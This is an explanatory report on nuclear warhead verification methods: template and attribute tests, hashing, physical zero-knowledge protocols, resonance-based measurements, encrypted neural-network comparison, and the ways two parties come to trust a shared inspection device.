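Storing no secret at all would be safer. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file. The inspector could keep a hash of the reference measurement and compare it with a hash of each new one, but the two would match only if the measurements were identical, because changing one digit of a file changes its code completely.

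Comparing hashes shows only whether two measurements are identical, but repeated measurements of the same warhead vary slightly. If the first gives 10,000 counts in some energy group and the second gives 10,073, their hashes will look unrelated. When the expected count is 10,000, two readings will agree exactly only about once in 350 tries, and all 17 groups would have to agree at once, so practically every genuine item would fail.

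A hash can still protect the template, because the template does not vary. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, store the template as holes in a punched card. The card holds 12 numbers that describe the spectrum, plus arbitrary padding chosen by the host. Without the padding, an inspector might find the spectrum by hashing likely guesses until one matched. The machine displays the card's hash, which the inspector writes down. This hash is a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes data without showing them, so that someone can check them later. At each inspection, the machine displays the hash again to show that the host has brought the same card. It then uses a chi-square test to compare the new reading with the card. If the host later agrees to reveal part of the template, the two sides can cover the card with a mask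 that has openings over that part.

Glaser and colleagues compared a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball with its own template 100 times, and it passed every time by a good margin. This shows that the test tolerates random counting errors, but not how well it would tolerate differences between warheads of the same type, which the researchers expect to widen the spread of results.

Others have tried to make the hash tolerate noise. In *Low-Intrusion Techniques and Sensitive Information Management for Warhead Counting and Verification* (2011), Jarman, Pitts and colleagues reduced radiation images to coarse summaries, so that two images of the same object would give identical summaries and therefore identical hashes. They tried this on ten images of two beakers filled with epoxy of different densities. At one level of coarseness, all the images of the first beaker matched each other and none matched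 the second. But a summary that is too coarse makes everything match, and one that is too fine might let an expert reconstruct the secret. *Secure Image Hash Comparison for Warhead Verification* (Bruillard, Jarman and Robinson, 2014) showed that large classes of these noise-tolerant hashes are probably not cryptographically secure.

### Templates or attributes

The main drawback of templates is that secret data must be stored between inspections, whereas an attribute machine can delete its data after each test. Yan and Glaser report that unresolved worries about the sensitivity of templates helped to turn research towards attributes in the 1990s. The other reason was a plan to store Russian plutonium at a site called Mayak, where inspectors would have needed to check that it came from weapons.

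Templates leave less to negotiate because the parties need to agree only on how to compare two measurements and how much difference to allow, not on a public threshold for every property. They can therefore use properties that no host would discuss openly. Kane and colleagues describe, for example, a detector that moves along a weapon and measures the size and position of the parts inside. A fake would then have to reproduce a warhead's layout as well as its spectrum.

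Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to fool, and the published tests mostly support this. Tewell reports that engineers tried three systems in a demonstration at Pantex, including CIVET and the forerunner of TRIS. Different types of weapon were clearly distinguishable, but individual weapons of the same type were very difficult to tell apart. In a blind test, an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, but it had no information barrier. Distinguishing real weapons from each other is also easier than detecting an object built to deceive the machine. Fetter and Cochran thought it highly unlikely that a dummy with less nuclear material could match a warhead's gamma rays, but said that weapon designers were better placed to judge.

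They also suggested keeping the spectrum of every warhead that passed. A shortfall too small to notice in one warhead would stand out if a large share of them had it. This would catch more cheating, but the machine would also hold many more secrets that need protection.

Templates are less convenient when designs vary, because each type of warhead needs its own reference. If a host modified a type, its warheads might no longer match. Attributes can cover several types, but only with ranges wide enough to fit them all, which lets more false items through. Yan and Glaser describe a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty under which inspectors measure many items of one type, while attributes suit a mixture of types with similar features. Kane and colleagues would use both, with quick attribute checks on some items and templates for greater assurance or to resolve odd results.

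### Where the first template comes from

Template comparison works only if the reference item is a real warhead. If the host supplied a dummy, the machine would pass every identical dummy and reject the real warheads. Vavrek and colleagues note that the value of every later measurement depends on this first item. Measuring it more carefully does not solve the problem, because a measurement that could prove that an unknown object is a warhead would make the template unnecessary.

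Published proposals rely instead on where the item comes from. A country that depends on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to arm them with working warheads. Under Fetter and Cochran's plan, the host lists every place where it deploys or stores the warhead type. Inspectors visit several of them at short notice and choose about ten warheads at random. The two sides put the warheads in tagged and sealed containers, ship them to the dismantlement plant, check the seals and measure all ten.

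Choosing references at random makes cheating harder. To have an even chance of getting a dummy chosen as a single reference, the host would have to replace half of the warheads with dummies. Choosing ten references protects the inspector further, because even if only one warhead in ten were a dummy, there would be about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one in the sample. The computer would compare each warhead in the sample with the rest, then each pair with the rest and so on, and warn the inspectors if some looked different. Without this check, a host could include odd items to make the natural variation look large, which would make every later test less strict.

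Newer proposals are similar. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a random launch site and pick a warhead from an intercontinental missile on active duty. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), both sides then escort the warhead to the dismantlement site. In a curtained area, the host's technicians take apart this reference warhead and the one being tested, and nobody can bring in or remove other objects. The inspectors then compare the two pits. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still bases confidence in the reference on "situational context", such as the fact that it came from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. In 35 years, researchers have improved the measurements far more than the methods for establishing that the reference is genuine.

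The argument from deterrence is weaker for warheads in storage, where a dummy would weaken the host's deterrent less, and inspectors cannot choose a deployed example of a type that the host has already taken off its missiles. Kane and colleagues suggest that inspectors could instead measure many stored items that the host has declared to be the same type and derive the reference from the results. Matching results would show that the items were alike, but a batch of identical dummies would match too. Tewell mentions attribute measurements as another way to establish the template, but plutonium that was never in a warhead could also pass those.

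Tewell also asks whether the host should have to demonstrate a true negative, an item that ought to fail and does. That would rule out a machine that passes everything. Another open challenge Tewell lists is how the two sides should resolve the matter if a genuine item fails.

Choosing the reference is also intrusive. The host must let foreign inspectors into its missile bases at short notice, which is the kind of access Coe and Vaynman expect states to resist. The inspectors must trust the seals and escorts all the way from the missile to the detector.

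Yan and Glaser point out that even without a trusted reference, a template can confirm that several items are identical, or that an item is the same one inspectors measured earlier. Sandia intended TRIS partly for the second use, to keep track of items in storage.

Templates depend on warheads being built consistently, and Fetter and Cochran call warheads perhaps the most carefully constructed items on the planet. To use the method for anything else, inspectors would need a stable, trusted example of either the permitted thing or the forbidden one. An item would raise suspicion if it failed to match a permitted example or if it matched a forbidden one. With a forbidden example, a violator only has to alter the item enough to avoid a match. Inspectors could catch altered copies by allowing for larger differences, but they would then flag more harmless items too.

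## Physical zero-knowledge tests: comparing objects without recording their secrets

A template machine measures a warhead in detail and then has to keep the result secret. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording an image of either, so there is no secret measurement to protect. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces the inspector that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that two objects are the same. As with any template, the inspector needs separate reason to believe that one of them is a real warhead.

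### The marble game

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, N, without telling him what N is. Before he arrives, she puts 100 − N marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each.

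Suppose the cups actually hold 30 and 40 marbles. Alice could put 70 in one bucket and 60 in the other and hope that Bob pairs them as she planned. If he does, he finds 100 in each. If he pairs them the other way, he finds 90 and 110. Bob therefore has an even chance of catching her. If they play five times with fresh buckets, her chance of fooling him every time is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

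In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors. Some parts of the object block more neutrons than others, so ordinary detectors would record a shadow picture, or radiograph. The host prevents this by preloading the detectors in private. If a detector would count N_max neutrons with nothing in the way and N_ref behind a genuine warhead, the host preloads it with N_max − N_ref counts. After the inspection, every detector behind a genuine warhead should show N_max, so the picture is uniform. The inspector decides at random which preloaded set goes with which object, just as Bob chose the buckets.

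The 2014 proposal rested on computer simulations. The target was a ball that engineers use to calibrate imaging systems for nuclear weapons. It was 19 centimetres across, with layers of plastic, graphite and metals. According to Physics World, the simulated test could detect the removal or replacement of one of the metals even with fairly small doses of neutrons.

In an earlier design, described in the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the same three researchers had the host start each pair of detectors at the same random number. In their marble version, Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets and Bob checks nine of them, which gives him confidence that the last pair also matches. The final readings look random, but the inspector can compare one with the other. This design needed a hypothetical detector that would keep only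 a few digits of its count, while the later design needs only a detector that adds.

### Why a flat count reveals nothing

One way to check that a procedure is zero-knowledge is to ask whether the inspector could have produced the results without running it. Bob could have written "100 and 100" at home. A weapons inspector could do almost the same, except that neutron counts vary randomly, following a Poisson distribution. The variance of this distribution equals its average, so the typical error is the square root of the average. Philippe and colleagues, who built the first working version, point out that neither the average nor the random variation can be allowed to carry information.

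The second requirement is easy to miss. Suppose N_max is 1,000, and two detectors would count 100 and 900 neutrons behind the warhead. If the host preloaded them with exactly 900 and 100, both totals would average 1,000. But only the number of neutrons arriving during the inspection would vary, so the first total would typically differ from 1,000 by about 10 and the second by about 30. After enough repeats, an inspector could use this variation to infer the counts of 100 and 900 that the preloads were meant to hide.

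The solution is to preload the detectors with a real neutron beam, so that the head start varies at random too. The sum of two independent Poisson variables is also a Poisson variable:

Poisson(N_max − N_ref) + Poisson(N_ref) = Poisson(N_max)

N_ref does not appear on the right, so the result no longer depends on the warhead. The inspector could have generated the same numbers on a computer before the visit.

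Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, turn this into a general definition. Let X and X′ be any two objects for which the host's claim is true, and let Y be what the inspector observes. A physical proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if

p(Y | X) = p(Y | X′)

This condition is weaker than the independence condition of Reinhardt and colleagues, because it compares only objects that satisfy the claim. A false item can produce a different result, but all true items must produce results with the same probabilities. A looser version, statistical zero-knowledge, requires only that no statistical test could tell the results apart. It allows for the slight differences between any two objects built from the same blueprints.

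By this definition, an ordinary information barrier with a green and a red light is also zero-knowledge, provided that both sides can trust the machine. But it needs complicated equipment to produce that simple answer. The Princeton team chose simple equipment that outputs a whole set of counts, which is safe to show only because it is flat.

### The Princeton experiment

Philippe and colleagues used glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a superheated liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can boil and leave a visible bubble. The bubbles stay until someone compresses the gel under high pressure, so bubbles from successive exposures accumulate in each tube without electronics. The tubes do not respond to gamma rays.

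A full inspection would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on N_max and on a statistical test. The host makes the detectors, and the inspector picks some to use and can take the others home to check.
2. The host, working alone, takes radiographs from several angles and at several neutron energies, and preloads one set of detectors for each object.
3. The inspector names an angle and an energy, then assigns the sets at random to the reference warhead and the other items.
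4. The host exposes the objects to the beam while both sides monitor it with their own instruments.
5. Both sides count the bubbles and test whether the counts fit a Poisson distribution with an average of N_max.
6. The inspector selects some of the used detectors. The host clears them and exposes them again to show that they work.

The experiment tested only part of this, using one angle and one neutron energy, 14 million electronvolts (MeV). The "warhead" was made of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven detectors in a row behind it. The team kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles per detector, because bubbles hide one another in the photographs used to count them. They repeated each test ten times and added the counts, so a detector behind a genuine item should have had a total of about 1,191 bubbles.

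They tested one valid arrangement and four altered ones. In the table below, the test statistic measures how far the seven totals were from flat, and P is the probability that a valid item would differ at least that much by chance.

| Cubes under the hood | Test statistic | P |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
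| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The test clearly detected the first three alterations, but any rule strict enough to reject the last one would also reject about one genuine item in 77. That alteration would have passed at the false-alarm rate of one in a million that Fetter and Cochran proposed. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small.

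The valid result was flat to within the expected error, but this error was larger than in the ideal design. The variance was 2N_max + N_ref instead of N_max, because the calibration and the host's own radiograph of the reference also had random errors. The N_ref term depends on the object, so in principle the variation could have carried some information about it. The parties can make both extra errors as small as they want by doing more calibration runs and taking more radiographs.

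### How often a cheating host would escape

A host that presents fakes must also decide how to preload the detectors. Let n be the total number of objects, including the reference, and let β be the greatest chance that an object passes with the wrong kind of preload. If the number of fake preloads differs from the number of fakes, at least one object must get the wrong kind, so the host escapes detection with probability at most β.

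The host does better by preparing exactly one fake preload for each fake. With s fakes, the inspector's random choice will match them all correctly with probability 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s objects out of n. The chance is greatest when there is only one fake or when everything except the reference is fake. In both cases it is 1/n. If the host is unlucky, there is a mismatch, and the test still misses it with a probability of at most β. Altogether,

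P(escape) ≤ 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

For ten objects and a miss rate of 0.1, this gives 1/10 + (9/10 × 0.1) = 0.19.

A host could therefore replace all nine inspected warheads with fakes and escape detection nearly one time in five. Philippe and colleagues think the risk of being caught may be enough to deter cheating. A government determined to keep nine warheads might disagree, but a second round with new preloads and a new random assignment would cut the bound to about 0.036, and a third would cut it to about 0.007. Each extra round also gives an honest host another chance to fail by accident, so the parties have to weigh both kinds of error when choosing the number of rounds.

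The bound also assumes that the inspector tests at an angle and energy where the fake looks different from the reference. The argument requires such a combination to exist but does not identify it.

Larger batches make a cheating host more likely to be caught. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of comparing 25 items with one reference. If one of the 25 is a fake and the host has prepared a matching preload for it, the inspector has only a 1 in 26 chance of pairing them. The host therefore has a 96 per cent chance of getting caught, if the test always detects a mismatch.

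### Sandia's objections

*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a September 2014 meeting at Sandia where specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control reviewed the proposal. The specialists particularly liked the inspector's last-minute choice, because it gives confidence that the objects match even if nobody has confirmed that the equipment and preloads are identical. They also thought bubble detectors and preloading might be useful for template measurements in general. But they agreed that the scheme was closer to template matching than to a zero-knowledge protocol in the cryptographer's sense.

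They worried most that a technical fault could reveal an honest host's secrets. A preload is a negative image of the warhead, and part of it remains visible wherever the exposure fails to cancel it. If the object is slightly out of position, the edges of its components will show up as lines. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the whole negative stays on the detectors. A smaller misalignment might pass every individual test, but an inspector who kept the counts could combine them over many inspections and see a pattern.

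Repeating a test also takes much longer than it does in cryptography. Two computers can exchange messages until the chance of cheating is negligible, but each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes or hours. The panel could not imagine doing many more than tens of measurements on each object.

Because the host stores no image of the reference warhead, the warhead itself must be present at every inspection, and the inspector must be confident that nobody has swapped it. The panel also wanted a demonstration that the equipment could reject a false item, but in this system a rejection would probably reveal part of the preload.

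Later papers from Princeton answer some of these points. Testing a large batch at once reduces the need for repetition. Philippe and colleagues accept that at least one reference warhead is necessary, and their procedure has both sides monitor the beam and check some of the detectors afterwards. To deal with accidents, *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* suggests adding a commitment step, which would let the host check that a mistake had not spoiled the images before showing them to the inspector.

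This last answer is only partly convincing. Marleau and colleagues had already considered letting the host look first, and warned that a host's power to withhold results removes much of the benefit of the inspector's free choice. A cheating host could call every failure an accident. The panel suggested instead that the parties shuffle the detectors before counting the bubbles, so that nobody would know which part of the image each one came from. One abnormal count would still fail the object. However, they were not sure whether the spread of the counts could reveal something.

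### The problem of isotopes

Researchers divide false warheads into isotopic hoaxes, which have the right shape but the wrong material, and geometric hoaxes, which have the right material but the wrong shape. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* points out that fast neutrons scatter in almost the same way from most of the relevant heavy elements, so the Princeton test may miss some isotopic hoaxes.

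The Princeton team would address this by using several neutron energies and looking for the extra neutrons that nuclear material releases when its atoms split. Philippe and colleagues included different energies in their procedure, but their experiment used only one energy and no nuclear material, so it did not test this approach.

### MIT's secret foil

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started with a measurement that is very sensitive to isotopes and then looked for a way to hide the result. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed the method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* in 2016, and Vavrek and colleagues tested it in 2018.

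The method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence. Each isotope absorbs photons at a few sharply defined energies and then emits photons. The operators send a beam with a continuous range of photon energies through the object. If the object contains uranium-238, it removes some of the photons at that isotope's energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil containing uranium-238, which absorbs some of the remaining photons at those energies and re-emits them. Detectors shielded from the object measure the photons coming from the foil.

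The more uranium the object contains, the weaker the signal from the foil. But the signal also depends on the foil's thickness, which only the host knows, so the inspector can't tell whether a weak signal is due to a lot of uranium in the object or a thin foil. The host uses the same foil for the reference and the item under test, so their signals should match if the objects do.

Vavrek and colleagues made seven measurements on five targets. Two targets stood in for genuine warheads and consisted of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic. The other three were isotopic hoaxes. The team measured one genuine target and one hoax twice to see whether the results were repeatable.

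They compared each object with its reference and expressed the difference in standard deviations. The complete hoaxes differed by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and a partial hoax by 4.6. The genuine target differed from itself by 1.7 when they measured it again the next day, mainly because the beam had changed. An alarm set at three standard deviations would have sorted every object correctly, but it would reject about one genuine item in 370 by chance. An alarm set at five would have missed the partial hoax.

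Measuring each object took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes that matter most give weaker signals, so the same equipment would take several orders of magnitude longer. Vavrek and colleagues calculate that a purpose-built facility, with a beam about 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors, would cost around $5 million. It could detect a complete isotopic hoax in 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one published model of a uranium warhead, and in about five hours for the most difficult plutonium model. They did not test geometric hoaxes.

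This system is not zero-knowledge, as its developers acknowledge. The inspector sees a real spectrum that depends on both the warhead and the foil. One isotope produces several peaks, and each peak gives the inspector another equation, so there might be enough equations to estimate what is in the warhead. To prevent this, the host can put plates of warhead material in front of the object and keep their thickness secret. The inspector could then work out only the total amount in the object and the plates, which is an upper limit for the warhead. The smooth background under the peaks might also contain secrets. It differed very little between the genuine targets and the hoaxes, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly.

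More measurements from different angles make a geometric hoax harder to build, but they also give the inspector more data. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, studied how much data would reveal too much. The detector in the MIT method gives only one total for each position of the object, not a picture. They reconstructed simple spheres of one, two and three layers from about 1,030 simulated totals with 1 per cent noise. They assumed perfect symmetry and a known centre, and left out the secret foil, so this does not defeat the MIT system. They also state that a very small number of measurements would not reveal the shape. The result still means that the treaty should limit how many positions the inspector can request.

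### Neutrons at resonance energies

Isotopes absorb neutrons, as well as photons, at particular energies. At a few electronvolts, millions of times less than the energy of the neutrons in the Princeton beam, these resonances differ from one isotope to another. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* proposed sending these neutrons through the pit and a mask made of similar material and shaped as the pit's complement. Every neutron would cross the same total thickness, so the image would look like that of a flat plate.

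The paper presents this as a zero-knowledge system that can also distinguish isotopes, which would combine the advantages of the Princeton and MIT methods. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulations, and inspectors might still learn an upper limit on the amount of plutonium. The host would have to make the mask thick enough for that limit to be useless.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the complicated mask with a simple filter of unknown composition and tried it in a laboratory. An accelerator produced short pulses of neutrons, which travelled about 15 metres to a detector. Fast neutrons arrived first, so the arrival time t gave the energy of each neutron:

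E = ½m(d/t)²

Here m is the neutron's mass and d is the distance. The detector recorded how many neutrons of each energy passed through both the object and the filter.

The researchers had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten to represent two of its isotopes. The reference object was a cylinder, 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten by length. After about five minutes per object, the test clearly rejected two isotopic hoaxes with different proportions of the metals. The researchers also designed a geometric hoax to look identical to the reference from the front. It passed from that angle, with P = 0.42, but failed when they turned it to 45 and 90 degrees. A genuine copy passed at all three angles, with P between 0.58 and 0.98.

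The host must supply a new filter for each angle. Otherwise the inspector could compare results across angles and learn about the object's shape. Engel and Danagoulian acknowledge that rotation alone would miss some geometric hoaxes and suggest moving the object as well.

The main practical drawback is that the explosives in a complete warhead block most of these neutrons. The host would have to take the warhead apart first so that inspectors could test the plutonium pit alone.

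Engel and Danagoulian aim to protect most of the useful information, though not necessarily all of it, and they explicitly do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge. In their simulations with a plutonium filter, an inspector could conclude only that the pit's mass was between zero and a value well above the critical mass, the amount needed for a chain reaction.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) reduced what the inspector sees to a few numbers. Their circuit counts neutrons in only two ranges of arrival time and never records the full spectrum. One range covers an energy at which uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons, and the other covers energies at which neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. The inspector divides the first count by the second.

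They tested the circuit on highly enriched uranium, a material used in real weapons, with a masking foil in the beam. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine sample and 0.482 for an isotopic hoax, a difference of six standard deviations. They used data only from the two days when the neutron source was stable, because at other times its output varied by more than 15 per cent within a day. The two counts still depend on the object, so this method only masks the data, but it gives an inspector much less to analyse than a spectrum does.

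Of the systems researchers have tested with real detectors, only Princeton's is designed to be zero-knowledge, and this protection holds only if the host is honest and nothing goes wrong. Both kinds of resonance test are better at detecting isotopic hoaxes, but they rely on masks, so the host must judge whether the combined measurement reveals too much.

### Neural networks that read encrypted data

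Another approach is to make a detailed measurement, encrypt it immediately and never decrypt it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) used it to compare resonance measurements of a reference item and a test item.

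They trained a neural network with two identical branches. Each branch reduces one measurement to a short list of features, and a final layer scores how similar the two lists are. The network therefore learns to compare objects without needing to memorise what a particular warhead looks like. All the data came from simulations.

The encryption software could handle only very small numbers, so they had to shrink the network and give it data from just one detector at one point on the object. They ran a set of 34 simulated comparisons 16 times, and the network was right 93.4 per cent of the time. It never accepted a hoax, but it rejected 22.5 per cent of the genuine items. Without encryption, the same network made no mistakes on these comparisons, so the errors came from the encrypted calculation, which took about 350 hours on a single processor thread.

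In a campaign to dismantle 1,000 warheads, this error rate would produce about 225 false accusations. Turturica and Iancu argue that an alarm would lead to a more thorough search, which would clear the host, but the host wanted to avoid such a search. They expect better software and specialised hardware to allow larger and more accurate networks.

Encryption protects the data but does not prove that the detector measured the right object. The analysis also assumes that nobody interferes between the measurement and the algorithm. The scheme needs an independent authority to own the algorithm and supervise the test, although it would see only encrypted measurements. Turturica and Iancu warn that a host with full access to the network might be able to deceive it.

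Chinese researchers are working on similar ideas. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol. If a new agreement included China, Chinese experts would need to be confident that the method protected their secrets too.

### What nobody has tried on a warhead

None of these experiments used a real warhead or a plutonium pit. The closest was the test on highly enriched uranium, which used a flat foil 0.7 millimetres thick. Kowitt and colleagues expect more complicated objects to produce more complicated spectra. They also warn that small differences in how the host positions the reference and the test item could make genuine items fail. They have not yet tested geometric hoaxes with their circuit.

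It is also unclear whether a fake made from other materials could pass. Engel and Danagoulian call for a systematic proof that no combination of other elements can imitate uranium or plutonium in their test. Philippe and colleagues say their system needs trials with nuclear material, different neutron energies and higher bubble counts.

University researchers cannot do much of this work because they have no access to warheads or classified designs. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want American and possibly Russian weapons laboratories to assess the methods. Those laboratories could also judge whether a mask hides enough, which depends on what a foreign weapon designer could infer from the measurement.

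They would also know how much genuine warheads differ from one another. Plutonium changes as it ages, and no two pits have exactly the same dimensions. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that a difference of less than ten years in age, or less than a millimetre in size, should not cause a false alarm in their test, but the real manufacturing tolerances are classified. This variation matters even more for the Princeton system. If it exceeds the random error in the counts, a genuine warhead will leave a faint pattern on the detectors, and could then both fail the test and reveal something about its design.

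## Trusting the instrument: how both sides check the same device

The Princeton team chose bubble detectors partly because they contain no electronics. Most information barriers contain a computer that both sides have to trust. The host needs assurance that the computer leaks no secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspector needs assurance that the light reflects a real measurement, which they call authentication.

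### Whoever touches it last

Satisfying either side alone is fairly easy. MacArthur wrote that engineers had thoroughly researched reliable systems for protecting secrets and for convincing inspectors, but not systems that do both. If the host builds the machine and keeps it locked up, the inspector has no reason to trust its results. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser says that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspector brings the machine, the host has to worry about what it might record.

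The one precedent solved only half of the problem. According to Glaser and colleagues, American officials certified an information barrier for use on a classified object while Russian visitors were present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

Checking the machine once is not enough, because whoever handles it last, usually the host, could alter it after the other side has finished checking. Nothing enters a nuclear weapons site without the host's approval, and a machine that has just measured a warhead may still contain secrets, so the inspector cannot take it home. A host could tamper with a chip during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping, as Philippe, Glaser and colleagues point out in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop co-sponsored by the Institute of Nuclear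 Materials Management. They also expect that inspectors would generally not be allowed to examine the equipment again after it had measured a classified item.

### Designing the machine together

If the two sides design the machine together, the inspector at least knows what it is supposed to contain. Britain and Norway jointly designed their information barrier, which by 2015 could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recommends that the parties agree on a full specification, including what data the machine collects, how it analyses them and every aspect of its hardware and software.

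They also wrote two versions of the barrier's program, both doing the same calculation, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but a program called a compiler has to translate it for the processor, and the inspector must trust the compiler too. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but corresponds closely to the instructions the processor carries out.

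Joint design does not guarantee that the machine in the room is the one the parties designed. The INMM paper notes that nothing can stop a host from secretly working on its own version or exploiting weaknesses it noticed during the joint work. The inspector still has to compare the finished machine with the blueprints.

That comparison is easier if the machine is simple. Geelhood (2001) advised American designers to document everything, lay out the parts so that people can examine them, disable unused hardware and use little or no operating system. Most projects did not fully follow this advice, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). The American prototype that measured six attributes had five computers. Its successor had only one, but it ran a version of Windows XP. Princeton's own first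 barrier, built in 2015, had open-source software but used a processor whose circuit design was proprietary.

Another option is for different parties to supply the device's hardware and its firmware (the software built into it), so that neither would control the whole machine. Helguero and Hammon of Sandia propose this in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*.

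### Choosing copies at random

The inspector can also demand several copies. For example, the host supplies ten copies of a circuit, and the inspector picks one to use in the inspection and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered only one circuit, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector will use it. If the host has altered more than one, at least one of them will be among the nine taken apart.

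Britain and Norway built their barrier from modules for this reason. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) explains that before an inspection the host could replace any module at the inspector's request, and the inspector could then check the modules thoroughly for alterations. After the inspection, every module could be available for checking except the one that processed the data, which is the one an inspector would most want to see.

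An American machine built between 2005 and 2008 combined random selection with "blind buying", according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Blind buying means buying ordinary commercial parts without letting the seller know what they are for, so that nobody has a reason to tamper with those particular parts.

All of this assumes that an inspector who takes an altered circuit apart will notice the alteration. If the inspector had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing it in each examination, the host could alter all ten circuits and escape detection with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. If the inspector could never notice it, demanding more copies would not help.

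Random selection therefore works well against a host that swaps parts during assembly or shipping, because the substitute will look different from the blueprint. It works much less well against tampering in the chip factory. By 2014, researchers had shown that a manufacturer could alter a chip in ways that available examination methods did not reliably detect.

### Known sources and glitter

Inspectors can also test the machine on radioactive sources that are not secret, as the AVNG's open mode allowed. Yan and Glaser suggest that countries agree on a "universal test object", so that everyone could try different machines on the same item.

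Such tests show that the machine gave the right answers for those sources on those occasions, but not what it will do in every other situation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that nobody can test every possible state of even a small program. A program that uses 1,500 bytes of memory has 12,000 bits, each either 0 or 1, so the memory alone has 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 3,600 digits.

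Part of the real template can also serve as a check. On the punched card that Glaser and colleagues designed, one group of numbers comes mainly from the calibration thorium, and both sides know roughly how much the thorium should contribute. If the host uncovered that group, the inspector could see whether the calibration was plausible. This would help detect interference with the calibration but would not show that the computer then made the comparison correctly.

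Once both sides trust the machine, they have to keep it unchanged. In the 2009 exercise in Norway, the inspectors mixed ordinary glitter into an adhesive and put it on seals that the host had supplied. The glitter settled in a random pattern, which the inspectors photographed so they could recognise it later. They used these seals on rooms and on the containers that held the mock weapon. The second version of TRIS, Sandia's template machine, had a similar tag with reflective particles to protect its own case. A seal can only preserve the trust the parties had in the machine when they applied it, so it doesn't help if they never authenticated the machine.

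### A barrier built on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser thought the best way to make electronics easier to check was to use very old ones. In 2019 they described a barrier called IBX II, built around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Processors had millions by the early 1990s and have billions today.

They chose this processor for two reasons. It is so slow and limited that it leaves very little room for a hidden function. It is also implausible that a 1970s manufacturer planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection system that nobody had designed yet, and that the flaw has gone unnoticed since.

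The 6502 is also unusually well understood. Its original design files are not available, but enthusiasts have photographed the chip in enough detail to work out the complete circuit, and others have used that circuit to build a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor may be better understood at this level.

IBX II compares an item with a template much as TRIS does, with the same kind of crystal and thorium for calibration. Two custom cards inside the Apple supply the detector with high voltage and turn its pulses into numbers. The computer sorts the gamma rays by energy into 256 channels and stops after 262,144 counts, which would take two or three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. It then merges the channels into 12 broad groups and applies a chi-square test that allows only for random counting errors, not for differences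 between warheads. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes long.

Kütt and Glaser measured sodium-22 and caesium-137 with IBX II and with a modern commercial system. IBX II performed essentially as well despite its old computer, because the crystal limits the detail in the spectrum much more than the computer does. They then made a template from cobalt-60 and tested the machine 150 times on the same cobalt and 150 times on cobalt with a weak caesium source added. A threshold of 100 clearly separated the two sets of scores.

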